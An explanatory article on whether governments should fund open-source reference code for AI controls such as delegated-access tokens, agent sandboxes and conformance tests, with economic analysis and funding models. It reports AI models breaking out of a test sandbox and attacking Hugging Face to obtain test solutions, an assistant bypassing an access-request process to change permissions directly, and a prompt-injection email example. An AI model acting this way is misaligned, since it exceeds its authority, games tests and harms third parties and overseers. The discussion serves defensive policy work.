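# Government funding of open-source reference code for AI security and governance controls

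## What a reference implementation of an AI control is

An AI control is a technical or organisational measure that limits, records or checks what an AI system or its users can do. Many controls concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools, such as querying a database or sending email, with little human supervision. A company might use a sandbox, an isolated environment, to keep code written by an agent from reaching other systems. It might also restrict which files the agent can open, or keep a log of everything it does.

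Most controls begin as prose in a standard, a law or a company policy, and somebody then has to turn that prose into software. A reference implementation is working code published with a specification to show how to meet it and give others something to copy or test against. The British government already publishes some such code for AI, and the United States pays for open-source work on protocols for AI agents. How much further governments should go is disputed.

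Organisations already have plenty of written guidance on AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents and condensed them to 258. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) list the lack of implementation detail among five barriers that keep organisations from using this guidance. They responded with another guide, which draws on more than 1,200 resources and sorts the work by stage, level and responsible team. Its readers still have to find or write most of the software.

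### Specification, code and test

A specification is a written statement of requirements, precise enough that people can build to it and check the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *Reference Implementation*, defines the term as an implementation that people use as the "definitive interpretation" of a standard's requirements. Writing one proves that the standard can be built. Test writers can then try their tests on it, and other developers can use it to check that their products work together.

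NIST adds that a reference implementation may or may not have the quality of a commercial product. CPython, the reference implementation of the Python programming language, is also the version that most people run. But plenty of reference code is far from ready to be used as a production system, which is software an organisation relies on day to day, with real users, real data and staff who respond when it breaks.

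A conformance test shows whether another implementation meets the same specification. NIST points out that such a test is impossible if the standard does not state its criteria.

Code is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the usual definition and a list of licences that meet it. A company can publish a reference implementation under a closed licence, and most open-source software implements no particular standard. The choice of licence affects who will use the code. Hume gives the example of the CORE Engine, which checks clinical-trial data against an industry standard. Its permissive licence lets firms build the engine into commercial products without making their own code open source.

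### One rule, from policy to production

The rule "an AI agent may read customer records only on behalf of a named employee" can be implemented in more than one way. The agent could log in as the employee, or it could have its own identity and present the employee's name with each request. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), the technology executive Vinay Thakker rules out logging in as the employee, because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and the agent gets all of the employee's access. In Thakker's version, the agent may do only what both it and the employee are allowed to do, and the logs record both names.

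The specification has to define how a request carries two names, the employee's and the agent's. Much of that work exists already. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth, the common standard by which one application gets limited access to another. Programs using OAuth present a token, a small packet of data that an authorisation server issues and usually signs. The paper calls the borrowed login "impersonation" and the two-name arrangement "delegation". For delegation, the agent sends the server one token that represents the employee and another that represents itself, and gets back a new token with a subject field ("sub") for the employee and an actor field ("act") for the agent. The new token can also specify which service should accept it, what kind of access it covers and when it expires, which in one example is after a minute.

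The standard also allows impersonation. The token that represents the agent is optional, and a request without it yields a token that names only the employee. The company's rule is stricter than the standard, so its specification must add a requirement to refuse any token without an actor.

**The code.** A minimal permission check in the records service would do the following.

1. Verify the token's signature and expiry time, and confirm that the token names the records service as its destination.
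2. Refuse the request if the token has no actor.
3. Look up what the employee may read and what the agent may read, and release a record only if it appears on both lists and within the token's scope.
4. Log the employee, the agent, the record and the outcome.

The agent can read the records that are open to both the employee and the agent and that the token covers.

Writing even this much forces decisions that the one-sentence rule hid. Thakker gives the example of a support agent that sorts every customer's tickets. It doesn't work for any one employee, so he would run it under its own name alone. Step 2 denies that agent access to the customer records. The company may want that or may have overlooked the case, but it will discover the block the first time the code runs.

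Access is harder to check when one agent passes a job to another. The actor field can then name the current agent, with earlier agents nested inside. The standard by Jones and colleagues requires the receiving service to judge access by the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. An agent with few rights can therefore ask an agent with more rights to fetch a record, and a check that follows the standard will pass as long as the employee is allowed to see the record.

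The standard also doesn't say how to record an agent that exchanges its token twice in a row, a case that Binula, a developer implementing the standard, raised on the OAuth mailing list. The agent's name then appears twice in the chain, and a server must either keep the repeat or merge it. Access decisions are the same either way, because they don't take earlier actors into account. But servers that choose differently will log the same request differently, even if both follow the standard faithfully.

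*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale: existing specifications represent actors inconsistently, and companies fall back on proprietary conventions. The draft proposes a common structure and sets conformance requirements for each party to the exchange. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing as a standard, and it deliberately leaves the choice of which agents may act for which people to each deployment.

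Reference code closes gaps like Binula's, sometimes by accident. Later programmers will copy whatever the first programmer happened to do with the repeated name, and if the code has official backing, they will have reason to treat that behavior as the rule.

A conformance suite would send tokens to the records service and compare its responses with the specification. The service should refuse a token if it has expired, if it names no actor, if the employee is allowed to read the record but the agent is not, or if an earlier agent was allowed to read it but the current agent is not. The last refusal follows from the OAuth text. Refusing a token with no actor follows only from the company's added line, so a product could fail that test and still comply with OAuth.

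Conformance tests can show that an implementation does not conform, but passing them does not prove that it does, according to the *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* from OASIS, a standards consortium. Formal certification also requires test procedures and a qualified body to carry them out, which a code repository does not supply. NIST lists both as requirements alongside the standard and the test suite.

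A company that adopts the code replaces the sample signing keys with its own, connects its staff directory, and records which employees serve which customers. It also chooses how long tokens last, where the logs go and who reads them. Public code cannot contain any of this. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity by NIST's engineers, describes mistakes that mostly happen at this stage: people share passwords with agents, issue keys that never expire, grant access far too broadly, or approve so many requests that they stop reading them. A company can make all of these mistakes even if the reference code is flawless. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, which help with some of them.

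A correct check also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that it legitimately has. If an attacker hijacks an agent working for an employee who can see 40,000 records, the check will let the agent read all of them. Agents also overreach with no attacker present. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent dashboard owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. The article's fix ties each confirmation by the employee to a single action on a single resource, usable once. Code can enforce this stricter rule as easily as the looser one, but someone has to choose it and accept the extra clicks.

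### Which controls code can express

Code expresses a control well when a program can observe the facts that the control depends on. For example, a program can check whether a token has expired, but not whether a use of customer data is fair to the customer. The table sorts the main AI controls from most to least suited to code. In the table, an evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and attestation is cryptographically signed evidence of which code or workload ran on a machine.

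| Control | What reference code can fix | What stays with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach | The machines, and the exceptions |
| Identity and permissions | How a request names person and agent, and when to refuse it | Who may do what |
| Logging | What to record, in what format, with what protection against tampering | Who reads the log, and how long to keep it |
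| Evaluation tools | How to run and score a test | Which tests matter, and what score is good enough |
| Attestation | How a machine signs evidence and how others verify it | Whose signature to trust |
| Human approval | When the agent must stop and ask | Whether the person understands the request |
| Risk judgement | A record of the decision | The decision |
| Accountability | Evidence of who authorised what | Who answers for the harm |

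The controls in the upper rows have limits too. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent is asked to answer an email from Bob, but the email contains a planted instruction to send the reply, with the user's calendar, to a stranger. A permission check in ordinary code can block this by comparing the address with an approved list, and the planted text cannot influence the check because no language model takes part in it. But people have to write the list correctly, and Hayum and colleagues expect that most users will not make the effort. The method also does little against a corrupted written summary, which may break no rule that a program could test.

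What an organization can attest to depends on which parts of the system it controls. A cloud provider can sign a statement that a particular open model ran on its computers. Hayum and colleagues note that a developer who serves a closed model over the internet can vouch for the model, but not for the tools and instructions a customer has added, because the developer does not know what they are.

Human approval is in the middle of the table because code can make an agent wait for approval but can't ensure that the reviewer pays attention. An agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates, in the same submission's words, "merely an illusion of oversight".

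At the bottom of the table, code can produce little more than evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how a service at the end of a long chain of agents can verify that a real, accountable human is at its start. The nested actor field gives the service a list of names, but it does not show that the employee at the head of the list knew what the agent was doing. Liability is even less settled. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said in a panel discussion that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Legislators and courts made the existing law on delegation for estate agents and other human representatives.

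### Reference designs and open code

Government bodies also publish reference designs, which are easy to confuse with reference code. A reference design documents how to assemble a working system, often from products on the market. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence publishes designs of this kind. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes its plan for a practice guide on agent identity, based on a system it will build in its laboratories from "commercially available technologies". Such a guide gives the reader an architecture, build details and lessons learned. To run the system, the reader has to buy the products or find substitutes, and usually cannot inspect the products' source code.

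Open reference code comes as the software itself. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect*, an add-on to the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. Anyone can download it from Python's public package index, but it runs agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers under common management, which the user has to provide. The institute wrote the code for its own infrastructure, offers it as a "useful example", and warns that others may need to adapt it.

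A design made from commercial products resembles what many firms would buy anyway, and the vendors fix any faults themselves. Open code suits people who want to check how a control works, build a competing version, or run it without buying anything. A design made from products can also include open parts. Booth and colleagues, for example, are considering SPIRE, an open-source program that issues identities to running software. Commercial parts are easier to find. The Agent Security Index directory *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 tools in November 2026, of which 14 were commercial and two were open source or available in an open edition. The directory is not exhaustive, so the proportions are only suggestive.

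The policy question is whether governments should pay for open-source reference implementations, and for how much of them. NIST fears that without trustworthy agents that work together, innovators will face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) leaves standards to industry while the National Science Foundation invests in open-source agent protocols. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants federal research money for AI assurance and security, and warns that traditional bureaucratic processes would leave the government behind the field. The America First Policy Institute asks the government for security standards, deployment guidance and research on reliability, which could all be provided without software. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, the open-source leads at the US Cybersecurity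 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) call on every software manufacturer that uses open code to contribute to it. Opponents of public funding can argue that vendors already sell agent controls, that attackers will read the same code, and that nobody may maintain it once the grant ends.

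## Why companies may build too little shared control code, and when they build enough

Vendors earn money from the agent controls they build, but a company that gives its control code away earns nothing from it directly. This is because open code is close to what economists call a public good, which one party can use without using it up and which others can't easily be kept from using. If a company publishes a good sandbox for AI agents, a thousand others can download it without paying, and the company's own copy works as well as before.

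A company deciding whether to write shared code weighs the full cost against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to others. Often it writes something smaller for private use. Its competitors do the same, so each pays to solve the same problem. Or the company waits for someone else to pay for the shared version, which economists call free-riding.

Waiting for others to write shared code isn't always a company's best choice. *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (Blind and Schubert, 2023) reviews two decades of economic work on this problem. Johnson showed in 2002 that free-riding can stop programmers from writing code that would be worth having. Hawkins pointed out in 2004 that IBM still did better by investing in Apache, an open-source web server, than by maintaining its own, because other contributors bore part of the cost.

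A weak control can also hurt outsiders, and a company has little reason to count that harm either. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken out of a sandbox with no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test's solutions. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses this case to argue that the science of making AI reliable is a collective good which the market will supply too slowly. The case gives weaker support for funding reference code, because OpenAI could afford a good sandbox. ARI itself also puts much of the blame on how hard the research is, and free code that captures today's best practice would not make it easier.

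### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe a government that is thinking of paying for an open sandbox, and they give its net gain, G, in the first year:

G = q × N × (c − a) − B − M

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Organisations that would use the shared sandbox | 30 |
| c | What each would spend on building its own | £80,000 |
| a | What each would spend on adapting the shared one | £20,000 |
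| B | Cost of building the shared one | £1 million |
| M | First year's upkeep | £300,000 |
| q | Share of the saving that would not happen without public money | 1 |

Each organisation saves £60,000, and thirty of them save £1.8 million. After £1.3 million of costs, the gain is £0.5 million.

No single organisation would spend £1.3 million on the sandbox to save £60,000. If all thirty split the cost, each would pay about £43,000 and still save money, but any one of them would save more by not contributing and downloading the result. The others could still justify the cost if eight dropped out. If nine did, the remaining 21 would save £1.26 million between them, less than the sandbox costs, and the deal would collapse. A government can pay for the sandbox without having to assemble the group first. Companies sometimes fund shared code too, by pooling grants.

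Additionality, q, is the extent to which public money produces something that would not have appeared without it. The gain disappears when q falls to about 0.72, which is £1.3 million divided by £1.8 million. If a company was about to publish an equally good sandbox anyway, and nine of the thirty organisations would have used it, q is 0.7 and the government loses £40,000. If half of the thirty would have used it, the loss is £0.4 million. The sandbox's quality and users are the same in each case, and only the share of the benefit caused by the government differs.

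This is why q determines whether funding is justified, and it is also the hardest number to find. A government can get quotes for B and M and ask organisations about c and a, but q depends on what would have happened if the government had not paid, which nobody can observe.

The adaptation cost matters nearly as much. If adapting the shared sandbox costs each organisation more than about £36,700, the project loses money even if q is 1.

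The calculation also leaves out some benefits of public funding. It counts no saving for an organisation that would never have built a sandbox, even though that organisation ends up safer, and it excludes any harm that the sandbox prevents to outsiders. It also leaves out some costs, namely the economic cost of raising taxes and upkeep after the first year.

### What studies of open source have measured

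Advocates of public funding often cite very large estimates of what open-source software is worth. The best known is from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They estimated what it would cost to pay programmers to rewrite widely used open-source code, and then how many firms use it. According to the Open Logistics Foundation, they measured use by combining a census of open-source components in commercial software with data on open-source code in companies' websites.

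The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that writing open-source code once would cost around $4.2 billion, while its value to the companies using it is between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion. Newspapers repeat the figure of $8.8 trillion. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, firms would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

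In the terms of the worked example, $4.2 billion is B and $8.8 trillion is N × c. Open Path's *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software* explains that the 3.5 comes from adding the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that firms already spend on software and comparing the total with the $3.4 trillion. The $8.8 trillion estimate assumes that every firm would rebuild all the open code it uses. But without open source, most firms would not write their own operating system or database. Vendors would write a few and sell copies. The estimate also doesn't subtract the cost of adapting free code. This method would value the invented sandbox at £2.4 million, but its net benefit is at most £0.5 million.

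About 5% of developers created 96% of the value, according to The Decoder's *Study*, so the average is a poor guide to what one new project would be worth.

*The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European Commission, instead looks for the effect of open source in national accounts. It estimates that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that open source added €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU economy that year. The implied return of at least 65 to one is too high, because the €1 billion covers one year's labour, while the benefit comes from code built up over many years. Comparing cumulative costs and benefits gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of slightly above one to ten, or about one to four when hardware and other capital are included. The study also surveyed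 developers and companies, but only about 100 of the more than 900 respondents answered every question.

The team predicted that a 10% rise in contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to the EU's GDP each year. Two of its members, Blind and Schubert, later published much smaller estimates. They matched contributions on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, with economic data for 32 countries from 2000 to 2018, and separated each country's own contributions from everyone else's. GDP rose with the world's pool of code and fell slightly with a country's own contributions, which cost money at home and help competitors abroad. They conclude that without any open source, GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run in the average country and 0.8% lower in the average EU country. On their EU figures, a 10% rise in contributions everywhere would add only about 0.08% to GDP. Even the 2.2% estimate extrapolates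 from modest changes in contributions to the loss of all open source.

Blind and Schubert acknowledge that they count code even if nobody uses it, and that only about half of GitHub accounts can be linked to a country. Their data also don't distinguish control code, such as permission checks, from other software, such as video players.

Firm-level evidence is less favourable. Cerquera and Müller (2009), in *Open Source, ICT Infrastructure and Firm Performance*, studied a representative sample of German firms and found no gain in labour productivity from open-source server systems. Using open-source operating systems on office computers was associated with lower productivity, which they attributed to the cost of implementation. The software they studied is old, but implementation cost is the term *a* in the formula, and sandboxes and permission systems have to fit each company's own network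 and staff records.

None of these researchers estimated the value of an AI control. They give good reason to think that shared code can repay its cost many times over when many organisations adopt it. But they either assume that funding produces benefits that wouldn't have happened without it or don't examine the question, so their work doesn't show whether government money would add anything.

### Control code that companies already give away

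Companies have already published a good deal of control code. In 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released OpenShell, open-source software that runs each agent in its own sandbox, denies every permission the user has not granted and keeps an audit trail. OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent's process, so that neither the agent nor an attacker's planted instructions can switch them off. According to Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, OpenShell can run coding agents from competing companies without modifying them.

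Microsoft (2026) published its Agent Governance Toolkit in April. The toolkit aims to cover all ten risks on a list for AI agents that OWASP, a security non-profit, drew up a few months earlier, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that users can install its seven packages separately and that Microsoft intends to hand the project to a foundation. The toolkit, like OpenShell, has a permissive licence. Anthropic similarly released Petri, an evaluation tool that tests how models behave, in 2025 and has since transferred it to another organisation.

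OpenShell is similar to the sandbox in the worked example, so a government that commissioned another general-purpose agent sandbox now would have trouble arguing that q was above 0.72.

Advisor Perspectives' 2024 column *Open Source Software Worth Lot More Than You Pay for It* calls open-source software possibly the greatest public good that the market economy has produced, and credits voluntary cooperation. Firms also have selfish reasons to take part. In a survey of more than 500 IT leaders, the Linux Foundation (2026) found that active contribution to open source returns two to five times what it costs. That estimate is probably too high, because the foundation depends on companies that contribute, and firms that already contribute are likely to think well of their decision. Even at half that return, many firms would gain by contributing.

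Companies' reasons for releasing code also help to predict which code they will not write. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* lists what technology firms gain from openness in AI: cheaper research, influence over standards, public goodwill and more users for their other products. NVIDIA packages OpenShell with its own AI models, and Microsoft's toolkit supports deployment on Azure, its cloud service. Companies have a reason to fund control code that helps sell their other products, but much less reason to fund a conformance test that those products might fail or an identity scheme that makes it easier for customers to move to a competitor.

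Kraprayoon (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. Companies fix the failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. He expects them to neglect defences against hostile states, which take years of research, and dangers that arise when many agents interact, for which nobody knows who would be liable. Hardware for verifying what AI chips are doing is a more extreme case, since it hardly has a market yet. For controls like these, q may still be close to 1, though the science behind some of them is so unsettled that there is no specification to implement.

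A company can also change its mind about sharing code. R Street Institute doubts that technology firms will stay open once openness threatens their competitive advantage. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies such as Meta can stop releasing AI models, or attach tighter licences to new ones, at any time. The versions of OpenShell already published will remain free to use, but NVIDIA doesn't have to keep fixing them. This is a reason to pay somebody to maintain the company's code, which would usually cost far less than building a rival.

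### Whether public money displaces private effort

So far q has depended on what companies would have done without government funding, but that funding can also change what they do. Suppose a company has a half-finished open sandbox, hears that the government is funding one, and moves its engineers to other work. Economists call this crowding out. The thirty organisations still get one sandbox, but taxpayers have paid for something the company would have paid for. The money isn't wholly wasted, because the engineers produce something else, but it has bought no extra security. It would be worse if a vendor with a better product lost its customers to the free one and closed. Most of the tools in the agent-identity directory described earlier were commercial, so free alternatives could hurt many vendors.

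ARI argues in reply that research spending by the US National Institutes of Health led to more biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. The comparison fits laboratory research on AI reliability better than finished code. A drug company can use public research to develop a medicine and patent it, but a vendor that sells a permission check gains little from a free one unless it can sell support or extra features on top.

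Evidence from France is closer to the subject. Contributions to open-source projects rose significantly after France began to favour open source in public procurement, according to a 2019 study by Nagle that APELL's *Open Source in Numbers* summarises. APELL represents European open-source businesses and has an interest in the result. Blind and Schubert link the same change in the law to a fall in software patents. Together, these effects suggest that government demand drew private effort into open code, and perhaps some of it away from proprietary software. But France was buying software, and paying for code to be written may have a different effect.

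The most direct evidence on whether public funding produces additional open-source work comes from Germany. Its public Sovereign Tech Fund has given €39 million to more than 110 important open-source projects since 2022. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to estimate what would have happened without the money. She studied twelve code repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects, including Python's main package index and the data-transfer tool curl. She built a forecast for each one from the records of 62 unfunded repositories that were similar in popularity and in how much other software relied on them. She fitted each forecast to the funded repository's history before the contract, then compared it with what happened afterwards.

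Compared with the forecast, funded repositories recorded about 144% more commits (individual changes to the code), merged about 176% more proposed changes, and received about 249% more new reports of faults and requests. She found no significant effect on the number of contributors or reports closed. The estimated effect on new releases was negative and just short of statistical significance.

The money does seem to have caused extra work, mostly by people already on the projects. That is encouraging, but commits are close to what the contracts paid for, and users benefit from releases. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency that runs the fund, also says the estimates are very imprecise. Projects that narrowly missed funding would have made a better comparison, but they had not agreed to the use of their data. In a companion paper, *Building a Method* (2026), she adds that a project may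 have several funders at once, which makes it hard to credit any of them with a change.

She did not test for crowding out, which would require checking whether companies cut their own spending on the funded projects, or on rival ones, after government funding began. A study of established projects would also give a government little evidence about a new project with no users.

### Choosing the design, and who gains from it

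Officials may also pay for the wrong code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, warns that public programmes tend to fund fashionable technologies such as blockchain, quantum computing and AI while neglecting the upkeep of older software. It wants a European fund that politicians cannot easily redirect. Blind, Böhm and colleagues reviewed open-source policies in Europe, Asia and the Americas and found that policies for the public sector often failed, even where they only told agencies what to buy. The convincing successes were in administrations that had made open source a core part of their digitisation.

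In the worked example, a bad design means a small number of users, N. With fewer than 22 users, the sandbox loses money even if the market badly needed one. But wide use wouldn't prove that the design is good, because people may copy official code along with its accidental details, such as the repeated agent name in the earlier token example.

Officials can reduce the risk by funding code that users have already chosen. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the French government, which invested in the core developers of scikit-learn under its 2021 AI strategy. Scikit-learn is a machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads. But a project with proven demand is more likely to have other backers, which lowers q. A government that seeks high additionality will tend to choose code nobody else will fund, and sometimes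 nobody funds it because it is a poor idea.

The last objection is that publicly funding control code is unfair, because large AI companies will use it too and can afford to write their own. Tan and colleagues argue that evaluations and tools written by volunteers often benefit large firms with little commitment to openness. They compare open AI to a free library so vast that visitors have to hire a private guide to find anything. Smith and colleagues add that dominant firms have used selective openness to entrench themselves while drawing value from other people's contributions. Even when companies fund open source, maintainers receive only 4% of their direct funding, according to ITPro's *The open source industry is booming*.

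A large firm can use the code without leaving less for a small one, and a hospital or charity without security engineers may gain more in safety than a company that would have built its own sandbox anyway. But adapting the code is hardest for organisations with the fewest engineers. Funding work that makes the code easier to adapt, such as documentation and installation support, would help them more than funding extra features.

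Governments, like companies, are tempted to wait for others to write the code. Blind and Schubert found that the loss from a country's own contributions shrinks as the country grows and becomes a gain for the largest countries, because larger countries keep more of the benefit. By their estimates, a small country does better to download code that others have written. They recommend coordination above the national level, for instance by the European Union, so that the countries that benefit also share the cost.

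## How governments pay for control code

A government can have its own engineers write an open control, or it can pay a company, a university, a new non-profit or the winners of a contest for the code. This choice determines who writes the specification, who builds the control and whether the public may use the result. The table shows the usual arrangement for seven funding instruments, though individual agreements vary and governments often combine instruments.

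| Instrument | Who writes the specification | Who chooses the builders | When the money arrives | Who owns the code, and its licence | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government engineers | The agency, often while writing the code | The agency, by hiring | As salaries | Nobody in the US, the Crown in the UK; the agency sets the terms | The agency cannot match industry pay, or new priorities pull the team away |
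| Service contract | The agency, before it invites bids | Procurement officials, from competing bids | On delivery of agreed stages | Whoever the contract names; open only if the contract requires it | The firm delivers what the contract describes after needs have changed |
| Research grant | The researchers, in their proposal | Expert reviewers | In instalments, mostly before results | Usually the university; open if the grant requires it | The work ends as a paper and a prototype |
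| Time-limited programme | A director sets the goal and the teams design the code | The director | In stages, as teams meet milestones | Usually the teams, with release terms in each contract | The director changes course, or time runs out before anyone adopts the code |
| Focused research organisation | Its founders, with the funder | The funder picks one organisation, which hires staff | In large blocks over several years | The organisation, usually under an open licence | Everything rests on one team, which closes without a successor |
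| Prize | The funder writes scoring rules and entrants design the code | Builders enter themselves and judges pick winners | After judging, sometimes with early awards | The entrants, under an open licence if the rules demand it | Entrants build for the contest and then move on |
| Industry consortium | The members, by agreement | Each member assigns its own staff | As work proceeds, from members and government | The members or a foundation, on a licence they agree | Agreement is slow, or the largest members shape the code to suit themselves |

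### Matching the instrument to the control

Government engineers can start coding before the specification is finished and correct it as they find gaps, such as the support agent that the permission rule in the earlier example overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect this way. Staff are the main cost. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that one technical employee at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so a team of four would cost about $1.4 million a year. The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and IFP expects senior researchers to need more.

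CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, and the president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP, which is campaigning for a larger budget, thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. With so little money, CAISI will probably put testing new models ahead of fixing faults in public code.

A service contract works best when the agency knows exactly what it wants. A conformance suite for a finished standard is a good candidate, because officials can check that each requirement has a test. A sandbox for AI agents is less suitable, because the threats change within months and every change to a signed contract requires a negotiation and usually a fee.

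Grants suit controls that nobody yet knows how to build, such as defences for large groups of interacting agents, because researchers supply the ideas and the agency only has to recognise a good one. But universities promote people for publishing, so researchers have little career incentive to write installation guides. In 2023 the US government asked the public how it should help to secure open-source software and received 107 submissions. Many respondents wanted direct funding for the foundations that support open-source projects, according to the White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024). Some also wanted the government to favour contractors who give money or code to the projects they depend on, which would fund shared code indirectly through ordinary purchasing.

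The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the model for the time-limited programme. It hires a director for a few years, with a budget and wide discretion. The director can fund several rival teams and move money away from those that fall behind. This is faster than deciding by committee, but projects can end because one person changes their mind.

A focused research organisation is a non-profit set up for a fixed period to build one tool or dataset, usually something too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. A single full-time team can do the integration and documentation that often goes undone when the work is split among separate grants. That would help with chip-based verification, where the hardware, the signing software and the checker have to work together.

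Prizes attract people who would never answer a government tender, and the funder doesn't have to guess whose approach will work. But the funder does need a score that judges can calculate. For sandboxes, the score could be how long each one holds up against paid attackers. Permission systems are harder to score because their quality depends on how well they fit thousands of different staff directories.

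Consortium members contribute engineers and usually the first users. AI models have recently found so many software flaws that companies have formed several such groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* counted at least five announcements within two months in 2026, including those of groups led by IBM, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. In July the US government launched its own scheme, Gold Eagle, in which federal agencies and private partners will collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. NIST's agent-identity project is a looser arrangement in which a government laboratory builds with commercial products. Additionality is a particular concern in a consortium because the members might have paid for the work themselves.

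### Who may use the code

Whether government-funded code is open depends on copyright law and the terms of the funding. US copyright law does not protect work that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone in the country may copy it. In Britain the Crown owns what civil servants write, and the agency has to choose a licence. Recipients of US federal grants normally keep the copyright in their code, and the government gets a free licence to use it for federal purposes. A hospital has no such right unless the grant required an open release.

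The funder also has to decide whether users must share their changes. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let a vendor keep its changes private. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source on the same terms. A copyleft control would stay open to inspection in every product that contained it. However, many vendors avoid copyleft code, and ordinary copyleft licences don't require a company to publish its changes if it only runs the modified version as an online service, as many sellers of AI controls do.

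Permissive licences usually suit a reference implementation better, because its purpose is to get many products to behave the same way. But they also let a vendor alter the code, break the control and keep the change secret. A public conformance test gives customers some protection against this under any licence.

Users with a source licence may still be unable to run the code. They may also need build scripts, test data, cloud services or a trained model, which a funder has to request separately. DARPA's experience shows how much this matters.

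### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA launched a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest is a rare case of a government using a large prize to obtain open security code, though the systems secure ordinary software and are not controls on AI. ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting* reported the promises made at the launch: up to $20 million in prizes, and help from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, to ensure that the winning code "is put to use right away".

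DARPA first planned to support some small firms through research contracts. In December 2023, it announced that it was replacing the contracts with prizes of $1 million each for up to seven small businesses (DARPA, 2023). *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that later came second, explains that firms qualified by submitting concept papers, so they received money before they had built anything. The change log in DARPA's *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024) lists two revisions of the open-source requirements in the contest's first four months.

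The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. Each finalist received $2 million on condition that, after the final, it release its system under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (DARPA 2024). In the final a year later, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Including the seven small-business awards, the prizes total $29.5 million, the figure DARPA announced. About 71% of that was available before the final, so in practice the prize worked much like a series of grants with eliminations between them.

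For the final, the organisers copied real open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in them. The seven systems then ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A correct patch was worth six points if it came at once and three at the deadline. An input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, earned one or two. Teams could gain up to seven more points by correctly linking all their findings about one flaw, and lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Frequent errors also reduced a team's total. Theori, a security company, had more points than Trail of Bits before this last penalty and fewer after it, so it lost second place and $1.5 million.

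The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, with 11 patched, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a slightly higher count and a less flattering account. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to the affected projects. Engineers reproduced all 27 candidate flaws, but some turned out not to be security problems. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so causing an error doesn't count as a security flaw. In other cases the projects had already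 changed the code.

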